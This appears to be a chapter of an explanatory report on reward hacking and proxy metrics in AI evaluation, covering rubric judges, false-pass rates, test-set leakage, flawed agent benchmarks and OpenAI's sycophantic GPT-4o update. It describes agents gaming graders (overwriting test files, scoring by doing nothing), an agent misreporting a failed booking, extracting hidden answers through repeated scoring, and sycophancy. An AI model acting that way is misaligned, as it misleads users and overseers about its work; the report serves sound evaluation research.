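The size of that gap proves little, because the weaker judge may give higher scores overall. But a fixed bias would move a judge's whole curve up or down by the same amount, so it couldn't make one curve fall while the other rises. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger judge's bias might not be fixed, since its errors could change with the model's style. They therefore also looked at the answers, and found that late in training these consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists.

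*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a rule for identifying when reward hacking begins. The researchers planted known biases in a judge so they could calculate each answer's reward with and without the bias. They date the start of hacking to the first training step where both the average difference between the two rewards and the frequency, among high-scoring answers, of the behavior the bias favors pass a threshold. Hacking that exploited biases toward a certain tone or vocabulary tended to appear early, while self-praise emerged later, so later audits are still needed even if an early one finds no hacking.

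Developers can act before quality falls. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends treating it as an incident when a proxy is rising but its link to quality is weakening, even if the system still meets its acceptance threshold. It also advises using the same expert labeling procedure for each release, because a change in the labels could otherwise look like a change in the model.

### Two indicators

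Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, reduced the comparison of the two curves to one number. They trained a model on yes-or-no legal questions but rewarded it only for citations, legal jargon and length. They also recorded a true reward, which played no part in training: +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. If M is the proxy reward and V the true reward, the indicator at response t is the correlation over the latest W responses:

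$$\rho_t=\operatorname{corr}\left(\{M_s\}_{s=t-W}^{t},\ \{V_s\}_{s=t-W}^{t}\right)$$

With W set to 128, the correlation stayed near zero and ended at −0.020, so a higher reward gave practically no information about whether an answer was right. Accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50% to 7.2%, mostly because the model stopped giving answers. The share of responses with an answer in the required form dropped from 90% to 10.9%.

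The cause of that drop is uncertain. The study capped responses at 256 tokens (short pieces of text) and required the answer to come last, so many of the longer responses may have been cut off before reaching it. The study also used only one training run.

The average true reward would have given a developer little warning that the model had mostly stopped answering. It fell only from 0.10 before training (50% of answers right, 40% wrong) to about 0.04 afterwards (7.2% right, 3.7% wrong). The correlation was more informative, but it showed that the reward had been bad more or less from the start, not that a good reward had broken down at some point.

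Sahoo and Shenk also designed a score to detect responses that merely look lawyerly. The score depended almost entirely on length, which the reward encouraged, so after training nearly every response scored close to the maximum. They conclude that a diagnostic must be structurally independent of the proxy it monitors.

The other indicator is the false-pass rate. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, use it to check models that judge whether an agent completed its task:

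$$\text{false-pass rate}=\frac{\text{failed runs that the judge passes}}{\text{all failed runs}}$$

Before the crew started coloring the tomatoes, 50 of 500 unripe ones passed, a rate of 10%. Afterwards, 370 of 500 passed, a rate of 74%. To estimate this rate, the manager has to cut open some of the rejected tomatoes as well as some that passed.

Quinn and colleagues gave the same judge two rubrics for 62 customer-service runs, of which 52 had failed. With a generic rubric, the judge passed 9 of the failures, or 17.3%. With a rubric revised against runs whose outcomes were known, it passed 6, or 11.5%. In one of the three extra failures it caught, the booking tool had returned a payment error, but the agent told the customer the booking had gone through.

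The paper describes this as roughly half as many false passes, but it is a third fewer, and a difference of three runs could easily be chance. The false-pass rate is also not enough on its own, because a judge that failed every run would have a rate of zero and the best accuracy of any judge in the study, 84%, without ever recognizing a success. With either rubric, the judge rejected 8 of the 10 successful runs. Of the 8 runs that passed under the revised rubric, only 2 had succeeded.

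### Hidden and renewed test items

Hiding test items stops a model from memorizing the answers or looking them up, and fresh items expose overfitting. NIST cites a test in which the company Scale AI blocked models' access to Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks, and performance fell by about 15%. Some of that drop may reflect the loss of legitimate help. The right restriction depends on the task. NIST now runs its coding evaluations offline, but its cybersecurity evaluations allow software installation and access to a list of approved sites. It also suggests hidden scoring checks, such as tests with values the agent hasn't seen, to catch programs that return stored answers.

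New test items don't fix a weak grader, and hidden items become less useful over time because every reported score reveals something about them. If a test has 100 hidden yes-or-no questions and reports an exact score after each attempt, a developer can change one answer at a time and see whether the score goes up or down. After about 100 attempts, the developer knows every answer without having read a question. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), ARC Prize had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024, and its organizers acknowledged the risk. Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, limits the leak by scoring entries on one part of the test set during a competition and on another part only at the end.

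In practice, reusing a test set has often done less damage than the theory allows. When researchers built new test sets for the image-recognition benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, accuracy dropped by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes most of this drop to differences between the old and new images rather than to overfitting from repeated use. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) adds that improvements on the original test sets largely carried over to the new ones. These results are good evidence about ordinary research habits, but weaker evidence about a developer who deliberately extracts the test set's answers.

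### Repaired graders

A better grader addresses causal and adversarial failures, in which somebody raises the score without doing the work. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, published the Agentic Benchmark Checklist for this purpose. It covers three things:

- Task validity: an agent can complete the task if, and only if, it has the ability being tested.
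- Outcome validity: the grader reports success if, and only if, the agent completed the task.
- Reporting: the benchmark's developers disclose the flaws they couldn't remove and estimate their effect.

Researchers checked ten popular benchmarks and found problems with task validity in seven, outcome validity in seven, and reporting in all ten. In the airline section of τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, 38% of the tasks were intentionally impossible, such as changing a ticket that allows no changes. The grader passed these tasks if the booking database stayed the same, so an agent that did nothing scored 38%, while an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%. In SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, an agent could score 100% without solving any tasks by overwriting the test files.

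Repairing a benchmark can also raise scores. OSWorld tests how well agents use a computer. In its web browser section, 13 of the 46 tasks had stopped working because the websites had changed. The broken tasks lowered one agent's measured success rate by 28 percentage points.

Benchmark developers can find some of these faults with little effort by running an agent that does nothing and checking that it scores zero. But such a test finds only the faults that someone thought to look for. In *CVE-Bench v2.0*, Zhu, Kellermann and Kang describe repairs to their own cybersecurity benchmark. One check had looked for a certain command in a log without confirming that the command had run. Success rates fell by up to 32.5% after the repairs, but the researchers still expect new and subtler problems as agents improve.

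Later benchmarks have used the checklist from the start. For *Automating ML for Science* (2026), researchers kept the test set away from the agents, had a separate agent calculate the scores, and used another to look for gaming. They also closed shortcuts that pilot runs had exposed. But the checklist gives each item one point, so a benchmark could satisfy nearly all of them and still have a flaw as serious as SWE-Lancer's.

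### Limits on optimization pressure

Stopping early, sampling fewer answers or penalizing changes to the model can prevent extremal failures, in which the target rises and then falls. These limits help less with regressional failures, where the target is still rising and stopping gives up real gains. They also can't make up for a bad reward. Sahoo and Shenk penalized KL divergence throughout, but accuracy on a smaller set of 84 questions still fell from 50% to 33% within the first tenth of training.

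Yang and colleagues tried to reduce the pressure on each criterion with Rubric Dropout, which ignores a random 30–50% of the criteria at every training step so that the same shortcut doesn't reliably earn points. In a second experiment, on science questions, the stronger judge's score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 under ordinary training, compared with 16.4 points when half of the criteria were dropped. A method that did the opposite, giving more weight to the criteria that best separated good answers from bad, ended with a lower score on the medical questions than no intervention.

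Dropout slowed the damage but didn't stop it. The audit was more useful, because a developer could have used it to find and keep the best checkpoint. Ordinary training peaked at 67.5% on the science questions, while the dropout runs finished near 53%.

### Weighted sums and minimum thresholds

If a metric omits something important, the obvious repair is to add it, but how developers add it matters. Suppose a grower scores tomatoes from 0 to 10 for redness and for sugar, and can gain 1.5 points of redness for each point of sugar they give up. The table compares averaging the two scores with requiring at least 5 on each.

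| | Redness | Sugar | Average | At least 5 on each? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 5 | 7 | 6 | Yes |
| 2 points of sugar given up | 8 | 5 | 6.5 | Yes |
| 3 points of sugar given up | 9.5 | 4 | 6.75 | No |

The average is again one number, and the grower can keep raising it by giving up sugar. The minimum blocks the last trade.

Different weights don't solve this. If w_R is the weight on redness and w_S the weight on sugar, giving up sugar pays whenever

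$$1.5\,w_R > w_S$$

If the manager values sugar above that level, the grower raises the score by giving up redness for sugar instead. At exactly that level, neither trade raises the score. In practice, the exchange rate usually worsens as one attribute runs out, which makes extremes less attractive, but the manager still has to know the rate to set the weights well.

Sahoo and Shenk calculate that, in the legal experiment, a reward for correctness would need a weight above roughly 2 before a short right answer could compete. A bare "Answer: Yes" earned about −1.1 from the reward for lawyerly style, while the average response late in training earned about 1.0. A developer who added correctness with a weight of 1 might believe the problem was solved, but a short right answer would still score below the average response.

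Thresholds create a different incentive, which is to do just enough to meet them. Thomas and Uminsky describe how some hospitals responded when England's health service set a target for waiting times in emergency departments. They kept patients waiting in ambulances, or put stretchers in hallways and classed them as beds. Official figures showed that 90% of patients were seen within four hours, compared with 69% in a survey of patients. People may misremember how long they waited, but the survey was a useful audit because the hospitals didn't produce its numbers.

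### Several numbers and human review

Thomas and Uminsky propose using several metrics without combining them into one score, adding qualitative accounts, and involving the people a system will affect. They cite the law firm Clifford Chance, which stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and adopted seven criteria, including quality of work and mentoring. Gaming several measures at once is harder than gaming one, and having several makes it easier to see what a developer has sacrificed.

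Their case rests on examples, not a controlled test, and it depends on the measures being different enough from each other. Citations, jargon and length in legal answers all rose together as the model got worse, so they did not work as three separate measures. A developer who has to choose one version to release will also weigh the measures against each other, even if nobody writes the weights down.

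People who read a model's answers can notice failures that nobody built a metric for, but rare failures are hard to find. If an agent cheats in 1% of its runs, a reviewer who reads 100 random transcripts has a 63% chance of seeing at least one case, and needs to read about 300 for a 95% chance. When NIST tested a range of models on Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity tasks, it found only four solutions taken from the internet, three by GPT-5 and one by o3.

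NIST therefore uses models to screen transcripts and people to check what the models flag. It began by having the models flag too much rather than too little, because staff can discard false alarms but never see the cases that the models miss. Showing the models the intended solution made them more reliable, as did combining the verdicts of several. Screening can also show why scores are too low. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, the UK AI Security Institute's review of 6,390 of its transcripts, found problems including agents refusing tasks and using their tools incorrectly.

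### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Human review helps only if the people in charge act on it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

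The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down often means something went wrong, but users can also prefer an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about tone and style. They didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. The company had to choose between these results and the testers' impressions, and it released the update.

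The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The A/B test was a weak audit because its measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had just added to the reward. A model trained to win users' immediate approval would likely do well on it. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The testers' judgment was vaguer, but the model had not been optimized for it.

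OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so we don't know exactly how much the ratings contributed. Siding with the testers is also easy in hindsight. A company that canceled a release whenever a tester felt uneasy might never release anything, and OpenAI didn't report how often such warnings turn out to be wrong.

The company said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat behavior problems, including those of personality and reliability, as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and A/B results look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some volunteers try certain updates early. It would also have helped to adopt a more modest policy of delaying a release long enough to build a new test when testers sense a problem that the metrics don't show.

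### The audit measure is also a proxy

One objection is that the audit measure is only another proxy. Tasters have their own preferences, the stronger judge in Yang and colleagues' experiment is a language model, and patients misremember their waits. If every proxy fails under optimization pressure, an audit seems only to move the problem to another measure.

An audit measure can be imperfect, but it has to be closer to the target than the metric is, make different mistakes, and stay out of the optimization. A taster who is a little too strict will still notice when the crew starts dyeing fruit, because the dye changes the skin and not the taste. The audit's imperfection becomes a serious problem when it shares the metric's weakness, as OpenAI's A/B test did, or when developers start optimizing for the audit as well.

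They can do that without meaning to. Suppose the manager compares 20 sorting machines by cutting open 100 tomatoes that each one passed, and that 60% of the tomatoes every machine passes are actually ripe. As with the 27 chatbot variants, luck will inflate the best result, to about 69% on average. Cutting open another 100 passing tomatoes from the winning machine corrects the error.

Fresh test samples won't help if developers have learned what scores well and begun to optimize for it. This could happen with OpenAI's tests for sycophancy. If developers adjust each version of a model until it passes, the model could avoid the kinds of flattery the tests cover while keeping others. OpenAI would then need new tests, or testers who haven't seen the old ones.

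Detailed feedback makes a benchmark unreliable sooner. One explanation for why benchmarks have stayed reliable is that researchers respond mainly to clear improvements over the previous best, which reveal little about the test items. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) shows that this protection can fail when a benchmark has several criteria and users can ask for the best result so far under any weighting of them, because the answers can leak information about the test set in every round. Publishing several scores therefore carries a risk when the test items have to stay secret.

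Developers can keep an audit useful for longer by limiting how much they learn from it. An exact score on 100 items has 101 possible values, so each report can reveal up to about 6.7 bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. A pass-or-fail result reveals at most one bit. An audit that developers use only to block bad releases will therefore usually stay useful for longer than one they use to rank every version.
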